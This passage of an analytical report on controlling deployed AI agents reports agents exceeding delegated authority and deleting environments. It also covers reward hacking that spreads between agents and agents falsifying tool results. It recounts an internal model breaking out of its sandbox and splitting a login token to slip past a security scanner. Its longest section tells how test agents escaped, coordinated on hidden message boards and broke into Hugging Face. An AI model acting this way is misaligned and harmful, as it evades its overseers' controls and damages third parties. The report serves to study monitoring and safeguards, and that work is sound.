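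Giving a government early access to a model would let more people test it, and could reveal problems that its developer missed or preferred not to publish. Requiring approval would go further, because an official could refuse the release. But the official would need to know which results justify a refusal, and would still be judging the model before customers had connected it to their email and databases. Approval before release is therefore better suited to controlling dangerous abilities, which depend mostly on the model, than to preventing an agent from overstepping in ways that depend on the permissions a particular firm gives it.

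### Tests from real use and gradual release

The best response to the evaluation gap is to make tests more like real use. OpenAI's October system card includes a test based on cases that users flagged. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI is starting to track the difference between tests and production directly, which should show when a test is no longer informative.

A developer can also build a test from recorded conversations by removing the original model's last reply and having a new model write another, so that the new model responds to a request somebody actually made. Li and colleagues found that this can leave traces of the original model. Even after they replaced up to nine messages, the original model's identity still accounted for 8% to 11% of the variation in how test-like a conversation seemed.

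Agents are harder to test with recordings, because if the new agent searches for a different file or sends a different email, the old recording doesn't contain the response and testers have to simulate it. Recordings also cover only the jobs that people gave to earlier agents, and users may trust a better agent with riskier ones. Cases flagged by users leave out oversteps that nobody noticed. Even with these gaps, a realistic sample is a better guide to ordinary work than tasks that testers made up, but it isn't enough on its own to test for rare disasters.

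Gradual release adds evidence from real work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors, recommends cautious, graduated rollouts like those in clinical trials for studying AI's effects on mental health. It also calls for benchmarks that better reflect how reliable agents are in real use.

The same approach could work for agents. If early users run 300,000 tasks and reviewers find no serious failure, the 3/n formula gives an upper bound of 10 failures per million tasks, and this time the tasks are real. If the reviewers would notice only half the failures, the bound is 20 per million. The early users also may not be typical, since people who volunteer for a trial probably know more about agents and watch them more closely than later customers will.

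A company can pause a gradual release when something goes wrong if it runs the model on its own computers, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. In either case, early users are exposed to the first failures. A gradual release is a low-risk way to learn about an agent if the worst likely failure is a mislabelled ticket, but not if it is the deletion of a database with no backup, because the company would find out only after a customer had lost the data.

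## Changes in an agent after release

A gradual release tests an agent only as it is during the rollout. The small firm's assistant may do well in a trial in March, but by September the developer may have updated the model, an employee may have rewritten the prompt, and the assistant may have saved six months of notes about customers.

### What changes, and what leaves a record

*Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes further training of an agent's model from changes to the memory, tools and skills around it. These can all change while the model stays the same, and changing them usually takes fewer resources than training. A firm that checks only whether its agent still runs on the same model will therefore miss many changes.

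| What changes | Usual record | What the record can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version name or announcement | Updates the developer makes under the same name |
| Prompt, harness and tools | Entry in the firm's code history | Settings stored elsewhere |
| Permissions | Account settings | Whether the reason for a permission still applies |
| Memory | The saved notes | How the notes affect later behaviour |
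| Skills and code the agent writes | Files, if the harness keeps them | Any approval or test before use |
| Customers, data and websites | None | Nearly everything |
| Other agents | None, if another organisation runs them | Nearly everything |

Normally, only changes to an agent's model, prompt, harness and tools are deliberate and can be tested before release. Its memory changes as a side effect of ordinary work, and these changes can make the agent less safe even without an attacker. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) describes an agent that helps developers with configuration files and saves notes about routine jobs. As the notes build up, working close to passwords comes to look normal, and the cues that might have led the agent to hide a password get lost among them.

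Agents that write their own tools raise a similar problem. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the same agent may both make a tool and check it. An instruction hidden in one email could also end up in a skill that the agent reuses for months.

The people around an agent change too. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to any system that acts among them, so the conditions it works in become less like those it was tested in. If customers discover that the firm's assistant gives a refund to anyone who mentions a lawyer, more of them will mention lawyers. Theirs is a position paper and its opening examples are imagined, but it also cites research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without communicating.

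### A deployed agent over five months

*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) measured how one deployed agent's performance changed from March to August 2026. The agent, Zara, conducts live video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1, which ran tens of thousands of them a week. Reviewers watched recordings of 2,611 interviews, in 14 batches about two weeks apart, and scored each interview on nine areas such as delays, sound quality and the structure of the conversation. Zhang and Esposito combined the scores into an index and compared it with the firm's code history, which contained three releases that changed how the live agent behaved.

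One reviewer worked alone until 21 May, when a second joined and took about half of each batch. The second reviewer's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first's within the same batches. Because both reviewers scored interviews from nine batches, Zhang and Esposito could separate the reviewers' strictness from the agent's performance.

The raw scores showed almost no trend over the five months, but the adjusted index rose by 0.53 standard deviations. From 9 May to 10 August, adjusted performance improved by 0.48 while the stricter reviewer lowered the average by 0.34, so the raw average rose by only 0.13. The first reviewer's scores alone also improved. Complaints about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to complaints about other technical problems. This fits the adjusted scores, though the absolute number of interview complaints did not fall.

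Correcting for strictness takes more than subtracting a fixed amount, because the second reviewer was much harsher about delays but flagged fewer critical failures. Around the April release, the agent's index improved while critical failures became more common. They peaked at 6.3% of interviews in May, then fell to 2.5% in August. A firm that looked only at the average could have missed the rise in critical failures.

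The largest jump in the index, 0.34 standard deviations, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, about seven weeks after the latest release. The firm may have changed a setting outside its main code history, or the developer may have updated the model under the same name. The mix of applicants may also have changed, since the share of software roles grew that spring. Zhang and Esposito couldn't tell which of these caused the jump, so some of the measured change may not have been in the agent. The firm could not have predicted the jump from its release history.

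They used these unexplained changes to estimate how quickly an evaluation goes out of date. If the firm stops evaluating, the variance of its estimate after h weeks is:

P + q × h

P is the variance left after the last evaluation, and q is the variance that unrecorded changes add each week. The estimate of q was 0.086², or about 0.0074. Over five weeks, those changes add 0.037, which brings the total with P to about 0.04. The square root is 0.20 standard deviations, as large as the biggest change around any release. After about five weeks, the firm could no longer rule out an unnoticed change of that size.

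The five-week figure is very uncertain, with a range of 1 to 21 weeks. The formula also assumes steady drift, while the index moved in a few jumps. Most importantly, the study measured the quality of interviews, and 73% of the critical failures were audio and video going out of sync. It doesn't show how often an agent with access to money or records starts to exceed its authority. Measuring that would take a similar study of agents with memory and operational power, and *Remembering More, Risking More* notes how little anyone knows about the effect of harmless memories building up.

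### Authority that spreads to new purposes

An agent's authority can grow even if nobody decides to expand it. Suppose the small firm lets its assistant issue large refunds during a delivery strike. If nobody removes the permission when the strike ends, the assistant can still issue them for ordinary complaints six months later.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, call this "overextension of delegated authority", one of 12 kinds of failure in their taxonomy. They searched 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents by product name, by the databases' own "agentic" tag and by the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They read the linked reports and kept 695 incidents in which a deployed system had failed in its dealings with people.

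Authority had spread in 44 of the 695 incidents, and in 28 of those the system was working with little human involvement. In December 2025, for example, Amazon's coding agent Kiro received an engineer's elevated access when assigned to fix a bug, which let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve changes to live systems. Kiro decided to delete and rebuild an environment, and a service from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, went offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

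In the Kiro case, the agent had too much access from the start of the job, because Amazon had granted that access to a person for other purposes, so the case doesn't show authority growing slowly. Microsoft Copilot is a better example of a permission outlasting its purpose. It continued to return material from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private. Amazon needed to give the agent its own, narrower access, while Microsoft needed to remove Copilot's saved copies when the owners withdrew permission.

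Another 56 incidents involved behaviour that drifted over repeated use. In one, a Claude agent ran an office vending business, and over three weeks customers talked the agent into giving away goods and cutting prices to zero, until the business went broke. Each concession may have seemed small, so a test of single conversations could easily have missed the problem.

As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, these counts don't show how common either failure is, and people don't notice that a permission is too broad until something goes wrong. The search also missed relevant incidents. Of 280 passed-over records that were checked, 23 belonged in the collection, which suggests that the search missed a few hundred in total.

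### A model that behaved differently in long runs

Even with the same model, prompt and permissions, an agent may do things in a long run that it never does in a short one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model did things that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed, and OpenAI withdrew it.

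In one case, the model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The user had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the contest's rules said to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's rules instead. Its sandbox blocked outside access, and earlier models had given up at this point. This model spent an hour searching for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and submitted its results. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

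In another case, the model tried to access other systems' private solutions. A security scanner blocked the attempt because it recognised a login token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them as its program ran, so the scanner never received the whole token. A control that judges each step separately could accept them all. But the model openly described what it was doing, so a monitor that read the whole run would have had plenty of evidence.

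OpenAI made four changes before it restored access:

- It built new tests from the failures.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better, having found that its models got worse at this as runs grew longer.
- It added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause the session and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to inspect a long session.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. One missed action was an attempt to shut down every process the model had permission to stop. The command did no damage because it timed out, which seems to have been luck rather than a sign that the action was low-severity.

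On his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the model but argued that the fixes mostly catch its attempts to get around restrictions without removing its tendency to make them. The training in remembering instructions is an exception, because it was aimed at the model's behaviour. But OpenAI reported what the safeguards caught and not how often the retrained model still tried to get around restrictions. If it tries as often as before, safety depends on the monitor recognising each new method it uses.

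Limited release still worked in this case. OpenAI found the problems before any customer had the model, and it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after restoring access. The case also shows that tests have to run long enough, since a half-hour test would have ended before the model got out of its sandbox.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also change how other agents behave. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Sumer Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about four-fifths of them on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The experiments used the faulty-test coding problems described earlier, where cheating meant tailoring code to pass the faulty test.

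Agents working alone rarely cheated. In teams, they could open a shared file containing their teammates' previous code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

This comparison probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because problems that were easier to cheat on may have produced both more cheats to see and more cheating afterwards. A later experiment avoided this bias by deliberately placing the cheats in the file. Adding one accepted cheat where there had been none raised cheating from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

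Catching a cheat didn't stop it from spreading. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them in the file cheated. One likely reason is that even a rejected entry showed the agents how to pass the test. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the file would help.

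Warnings from honest agents worked better, if they came early. When agents could see one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also placed a single cheating agent in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours and none of the code had an acceptance label. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

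The habit sometimes carried over to new work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then got a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to that of agents that hadn't seen a cheat. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Starting a new session may remove much of the influence, though agents with richer shared memories might pass on more of it.

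A test of a single agent can't detect cheating that spreads between agents, because the agent has no teammate's work to copy. The low cheating rate for lone agents may be accurate and still be a very poor guide to what the same model does in a team. To detect the spread, testers would have to include other agents' work, including bad work that has passed some check. It is unclear how often they should include bad work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and nobody knows how often one appears in real teams. Every task was also a programming problem with a faulty test, so other kinds of rule-breaking may spread less easily.

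### When no agent takes responsibility

Teams can also fail because each member leaves a problem for someone else, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same jobs to a single Claude agent and to a team of nine, with one manager and eight programmers.

One job was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They couldn't do both, so they had to choose between saving money and catching more cases. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27. Treating 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient.

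Teams leaned much further towards saving money than single agents did. Teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases, by 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and only about 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A firm therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's capability or from a team's results on another task.

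In the sepsis job, teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice that it was missing cases, and fix the problem once they had noticed it. When Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for these three behaviours, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4. The language model that identified the behaviours from transcripts had to quote evidence, but it also had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased it. The behaviours explained the gap less well in the news job.

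Testing agents one at a time would also miss this failure. Each programmer could write its part correctly and pass a test of it, while nobody checked whether the assembled program let patients die.

Group chats and reviews by other agents did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to focus on safety. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file. The safety lead alone helped fairly often, while the written requirements alone had a smaller and less consistent effect.

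A safety lead that can change every file can also do more damage by mistake. That trade-off is reasonable in a shared workspace where people can restore old versions, but riskier if the lead can also change live accounts. All the agents in the study were Claude models, and earlier research had found a gap on these jobs, so teams may do better with other models or on other jobs.

### Whether a firm can freeze or retest its agent

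A firm could prevent changes or test the agent again after each one, and both approaches work well for some changes. Version control, which keeps a dated copy of every prompt, tool description and setting, shows what somebody changed and lets the firm restore an earlier version. If the developer offers a fixed snapshot of the model, the firm can also avoid unannounced updates. However, a frozen agent misses improvements and security fixes until somebody approves a new version.

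Retesting can catch a bad change before it reaches customers. When micro1 tested new versions of its interviewer, reviewers' average rating of the test version fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, and the fault never reached the live agent. The fault was barely visible in the detailed checklist, so the reviewers' overall impression was essential for detecting it. However, Zhang and Esposito found no record of whether the ratings or the engineers' own tests prompted the fix.

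Paying the reviewers cost $7,806 a month, not counting the engineers' time. How often such tests are worth running depends on how fast the agent changes. In a simplified version of Zhang and Esposito's model, testing every h weeks has an average weekly cost of:

c/h + κqh/2

Here c is the cost of one round of testing, q is the rate of drift as before, and κ is how much the firm loses for each unit of uncertainty about its agent. Testing more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which gives:

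h = √(2c/κq)

If the agent drifts four times as fast, the firm should test twice as often. Zhang and Esposito did not know κ for micro1, so they could not calculate how often it should test. Tests are also worth paying for only if somebody acts on the results. At micro1, findings arrived every two weeks, but the live agent had only three releases in five months.

Repeated tests also need consistent scoring. A firm that uses a language model to score its agent should treat an update to that model as a change of reviewer and have the old and new versions score some of the same batches.

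Live memory is much harder to freeze or retest. The small firm could stop its assistant from saving notes, but then the assistant would forget every customer. It could test the assistant with a copy of its current memory, but the real memory would change again with the next day's work. The firm also can't test every combination of notes. If the harness picks 5 notes out of 100 for each task, there are about 75 million possible sets. Most will make no difference, but the firm can't know in advance which ones will.

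Testing can still show whether memory is making an agent less safe overall. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) keeps the model fixed, lets the agent build up experience on ordinary tasks, and compares how often it carries out harmful requests before and after. The firm could run the same test each month with a copy of its assistant's memory. It could also release new notes to the assistant in weekly batches, after a person has approved them. The assistant would then be up to a week behind on what customers had told it, and someone would have to read the notes carefully.

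A firm has even less control over agents that belong to others. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. If a supplier replaces its ordering agent, the firm's assistant may be dealing with a system that nobody has tested it with. The firm can't prevent this change and may not learn of it until an order goes wrong.

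## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their sandbox, shared what they learned with one another, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, collected login details for its cloud and messaging systems, and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

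OpenAI has more money and expertise for controlling agents than almost any other company, and it had some version of all four controls. The incident is therefore hard to explain if those controls are enough. But several of them weren't running on these agents, which makes it harder to use the incident as evidence that the four are inadequate.

### From the first message to the disclosure

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must turn the flaw into a working attack. The agent proves its success by retrieving a secret string, the flag. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal OpenAI package server that could reach the internet.

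| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message for other agents on the package server | No known response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | Around this time, an OpenAI team noticed messages and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the server | Staff traced an alert to the agents and let the test continue |
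| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | OpenAI repaired and rebuilt it, then resumed testing |
| 8 July | Regained internet access and set up a new message board | No known response |
| 10 July | Found 14 working Hugging Face logins | No known response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| 16 July | Had turned back to OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing its source |
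| 19–20 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and then to connect them to the attack |
| 21 July | Tests had stopped | OpenAI disclosed its role |

The events in May happened during training, on tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an agent was filling in a spreadsheet that depended on online files it couldn't open, so it tried to break into the package server to reach them. On 12 May, another agent needed a missing protein database file. It guessed that other agents might have the file and left a note on the server asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own.

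The repair in early July closed the route to administrator access and wiped the messages. Tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight agents got back onto the internet through a different weakness. The repair also hadn't changed the research model that led the attack, which OpenAI had trained during the weeks when the message board existed. On 8 July, that model's agents built a new board by writing messages into folder names.

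METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used the new board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the lowest overstepping rate in AuthorizationBench.

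OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered three days later that it had caused the attack. It asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen login details and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them in response to the attack.

### Why the agents kept going

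OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four behaviours that contributed to the incident: cheating to earn a high score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents.

Impossible tasks seem to have played a large part in the incident. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks can't be solved through the intended flaw. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, so either the estimate is too high or models had solved some of them in ways the test didn't intend. An agent given a task that couldn't be solved as intended could succeed only by cheating. Some agents had budgets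 that let them keep trying for days, and the agents that reasoned longest were the most likely to join the board.

Training had also rewarded cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not read. It broke into the place where the library was stored, copied it and received a high score. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings increasingly often during one of the training runs behind the research model. The timing is consistent with training having caused the July attack, but doesn't prove it.

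OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR later found that most of them had attacked it mainly to learn how the test's grader worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, but they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that a grader would check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

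Many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but very few stopped for that reason. This doesn't support the suggestion in Fortune (2026) in July that the agents may not have considered their work cheating. One agent paused because it recognised that it shouldn't harm real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. METR found that between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none of them tried.

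### Prompts and permission rules

The agents' task told them to use only the intended flaw and warned that they would fail if they used another method. They discussed this limit at length and then put enormous effort into getting around it. The test used a shorter, generic system prompt instead of the one OpenAI uses in its products, which tells agents to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

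OpenAI also enforced a rule against direct internet access, and the rule worked as written. On 9 July, for example, it blocked an agent that tried to connect. The agent then reached the internet by attacking the package server, which had internet access. Agents could set up a message board without an attack. In May, they used a shared login that OpenAI had given them for installing software, and in July they needed only the ordinary permissions for installing it. A rule that let agents install packages therefore also let them coordinate, which nobody had intended.

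OpenAI had removed some other protections to measure the most its models could do. Its products have filters that block dangerous hacking requests, and these would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym itself, so the test couldn't run with them on. That doesn't justify the absence of the action reviewer, the second model that checks risky commands in Codex, because OpenAI could have instructed a reviewer to allow attacks on the assigned program and block attacks on anything else.

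Hugging Face staff tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. The providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Staff instead used GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on their own computers.

### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI already had monitors that read chains of thought in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but they didn't run on these tests. Ordinary security monitoring did run, and it worked better than the outcome suggests.

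On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a security tool raised an alert about scanning of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. They may have thought strange network traffic was normal for a hacking test, and the agents had not yet attacked Hugging Face.

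The server's failure produced another alert on 5 July. This time responders found that agents had taken control of the server, and they repaired it. But the leaders of the response didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, even though a team had noticed it in May and responders had found it in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI published two accounts of its own on the same day. The technical report says that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter account says they "should have".

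OpenAI was also slow to stop the agents after receiving the alert that exposed the incident. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and took control of a research cluster. The alert concerned these attacks on OpenAI, and nothing had alerted the company to the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

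### Testing as a form of deployment

The harm in this incident happened during a pre-release test, which people usually think of as taking place before an agent can do harm. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, let some of them run for days, and connected them to a server that other systems relied on. The agents had persistence and operational power even though no customer was using them, which makes a test like this a deployment with the tester as the principal.

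The research model was never meant for release, so a rule requiring safety tests before release might never have applied to it. Even if the rule had applied, testing the model would have required running it. More thorough tests of dangerous abilities are also riskier, because the developer has to remove filters and give the agents difficult tasks and large budgets. Anthropic's models also broke into real systems during security tests, so the problem isn't limited to OpenAI.

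The test served its purpose by revealing how dangerous these agents were before any customer had the research model, but Hugging Face suffered much of the harm without having agreed to take part. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand, yet the agents escaped through flaws that nobody had known about. A developer testing what a very capable agent can do needs to assume that it may escape the sandbox, and to consider what it could reach if it did.

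### What OpenAI's later tests found

The best evidence that the missing controls would have helped comes from a test OpenAI built after the incident. It measures how often a model working on ExploitGym compromises systems it wasn't asked to attack. Adding the system prompt and harness from OpenAI's products, which takes little effort, could reduce that rate by a factor of more than 100.

If 5% of 20,000 agents given the generic prompt would attack outside systems, a hundredfold reduction would cut their number from 1,000 to ten. Ten agents would do much less than 1,000 and have fewer others to help them, but they could still do serious harm. A single agent worked out how to make Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets, and hundreds more turned to the attack after another agent reproduced the method and posted it.

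The real numbers could be very different, because OpenAI hasn't published the starting rate, the number of runs or which model it tested. OpenAI had stopped running the research model by 25 July, so the result may come from a model that behaves differently. "Could fall" may also describe the best result rather than the average, and the technical report calls the experiments preliminary. The test may not have included a message board, in which case it left out the influence of other agents. In the incident, more than 90% of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined the attack.

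OpenAI also ran its action reviewer on records of the incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run checked. This is encouraging, but a recorded run can't show what an agent would have done after a block, and these agents had often responded to blocks by finding another route. However, blocking an early attempt could have prevented many later ones, so the reviewer might have prevented more harm than its count of flagged actions suggests.

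A recording is a better test of a monitor that only reads, because such a monitor wouldn't have changed the agents' behaviour before it raised an alert. OpenAI says the system it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The agents later went from running code on one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours, so a day's warning would have been very valuable.

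This result shows that the evidence was in the records and that a monitor could detect it. It doesn't show that the monitors OpenAI had in early July would have detected it, because staff used what they learned from the incident to improve the later system. OpenAI hasn't reported how often the monitor raises false alarms on ordinary tests. Staff would also have had to stop the test when alerted, which they didn't do on 27 June.

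Tests on old records also depend on the records being accurate. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it studied, in which an agent had falsified the result of a tool call, for example by making it look as if one command had run when another had. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. The practical damage was probably small, because all the falsified results METR found were minor experiments and the steps needed to set them up remained visible. The agents also showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, which would have helped a monitor that reads it.

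No outsider has confirmed OpenAI's claims about its safeguards. METR's investigation did not cover those claims or OpenAI's response to the early warnings. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it. It was one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes what a fuller inquiry would need, including searches of the training data and experiments that remove parts of it to see how the model changes. Those experiments could also test OpenAI's explanation of why the agents cheated.

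### Whether the controls failed or were missing

Some controls failed. The agents ignored the task's instructions and got around the network rules. Staff received a warning but didn't stop the test. The repair in July kept the agents off the internet for only about two days. The test also ran without the usual system prompt, the action reviewer and the monitors that read reasoning.

The incident is therefore weak evidence that all four controls would fail together at full strength. OpenAI's later tests suggest that full-strength controls would have made the attack much less likely and probably shorter. OpenAI also calls the incident an outlier, caused by an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and contact between agents. This is partly right, since few firms run thousands of agents on hacking problems with the filters off. But the behaviour began with a spreadsheet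 and a missing file, so it wasn't limited to hacking tests.

The incident is much stronger evidence that an organisation can't assume its controls will be running where it needs them. People choose which agents to monitor based on where they currently think the danger is. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of reasoning on coding agents and paid less attention to research tests, which was reasonable until the tests turned out to be more dangerous. A firm that relies only on the four controls has little protection left when it makes a mistake like this.

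### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, removed the package server from the research environment, and stopped all use of the research model. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

Its longer-term changes address most of the causes it named:

- **Isolation:** Agents doing high-risk work run in stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network controls. OpenAI has banned them from reaching the internet even indirectly, apart from a controlled service that some tasks need.
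- **Monitoring:** Monitors must read the reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.
- **Training:** OpenAI is rewarding models for stopping safely or asking for help when a task is broken, and teaching them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.
- **Response:** It is writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a warning, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

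Some of this was unfinished when OpenAI described it in August. For example, OpenAI was still developing a tool to shut down particular kinds of test across the company and a way to stop tests automatically if staff don't answer an alert.

The new response rule may matter most. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that a very serious alert is false, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't. Under this rule, OpenAI's responders would have had to stop the test after the 27 June alert, because they had already confirmed that the activity was real.

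## Combining the four controls and limiting an agent's power

The July incident did not show how well the four controls work together at full strength. Each can make up for some of the others' gaps, but they protect less in combination if they fail on the same cases.

### How much several checks add

Suppose the small firm runs three checks on its assistant's outgoing email, and each check misses 10% of bad emails. If the checks' errors are independent, 0.1% of bad emails (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three. If every check misses the same emails, 10% get through, and the firm would do just as well with one check.

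Most real combinations probably fall somewhere between. Suppose 1% of bad emails depend on a fact that none of the checks can see, so all three always miss them. To miss 10% overall, each check must also miss about 9.1% of the rest. If those other errors are independent, all three checks together miss:

1% + 99% × 0.091³ ≈ 1.07%

A shared blind spot of only 1% therefore makes the combined miss rate more than ten times what it would be if the checks were fully independent. Adding a fourth check with the same blind spot would only reduce the rate to 1.01%.

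| Bad emails that no check can recognise | Missed by each check | Missed by all three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10% | 1.07% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.01% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give a more extreme example. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, and once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. They checked seven techniques, mostly ways of training a model, against seven conditions that could make them fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the conditions would defeat several techniques at once. Their analysis was theoretical and left out monitoring and tests.

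Anthropic's approval study allows a rough estimate of how much human testers' errors overlap with auto mode's. Auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands. The testers would have caught about 16 of these if their errors had been independent of auto mode's, but they caught only six. The commands that auto mode missed were probably harder for people to recognise as dangerous too.

Adding checks also blocks more good actions if each action must pass every check. Three checks that each wrongly block 2% of good emails would together block nearly 6% if their errors were independent.

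### Why checks fail together

One cause is that AI models tend to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different developers. Using a reviewer model from another company may therefore help less than a firm expects, although multiple-choice questions are quite different from an agent's actions.

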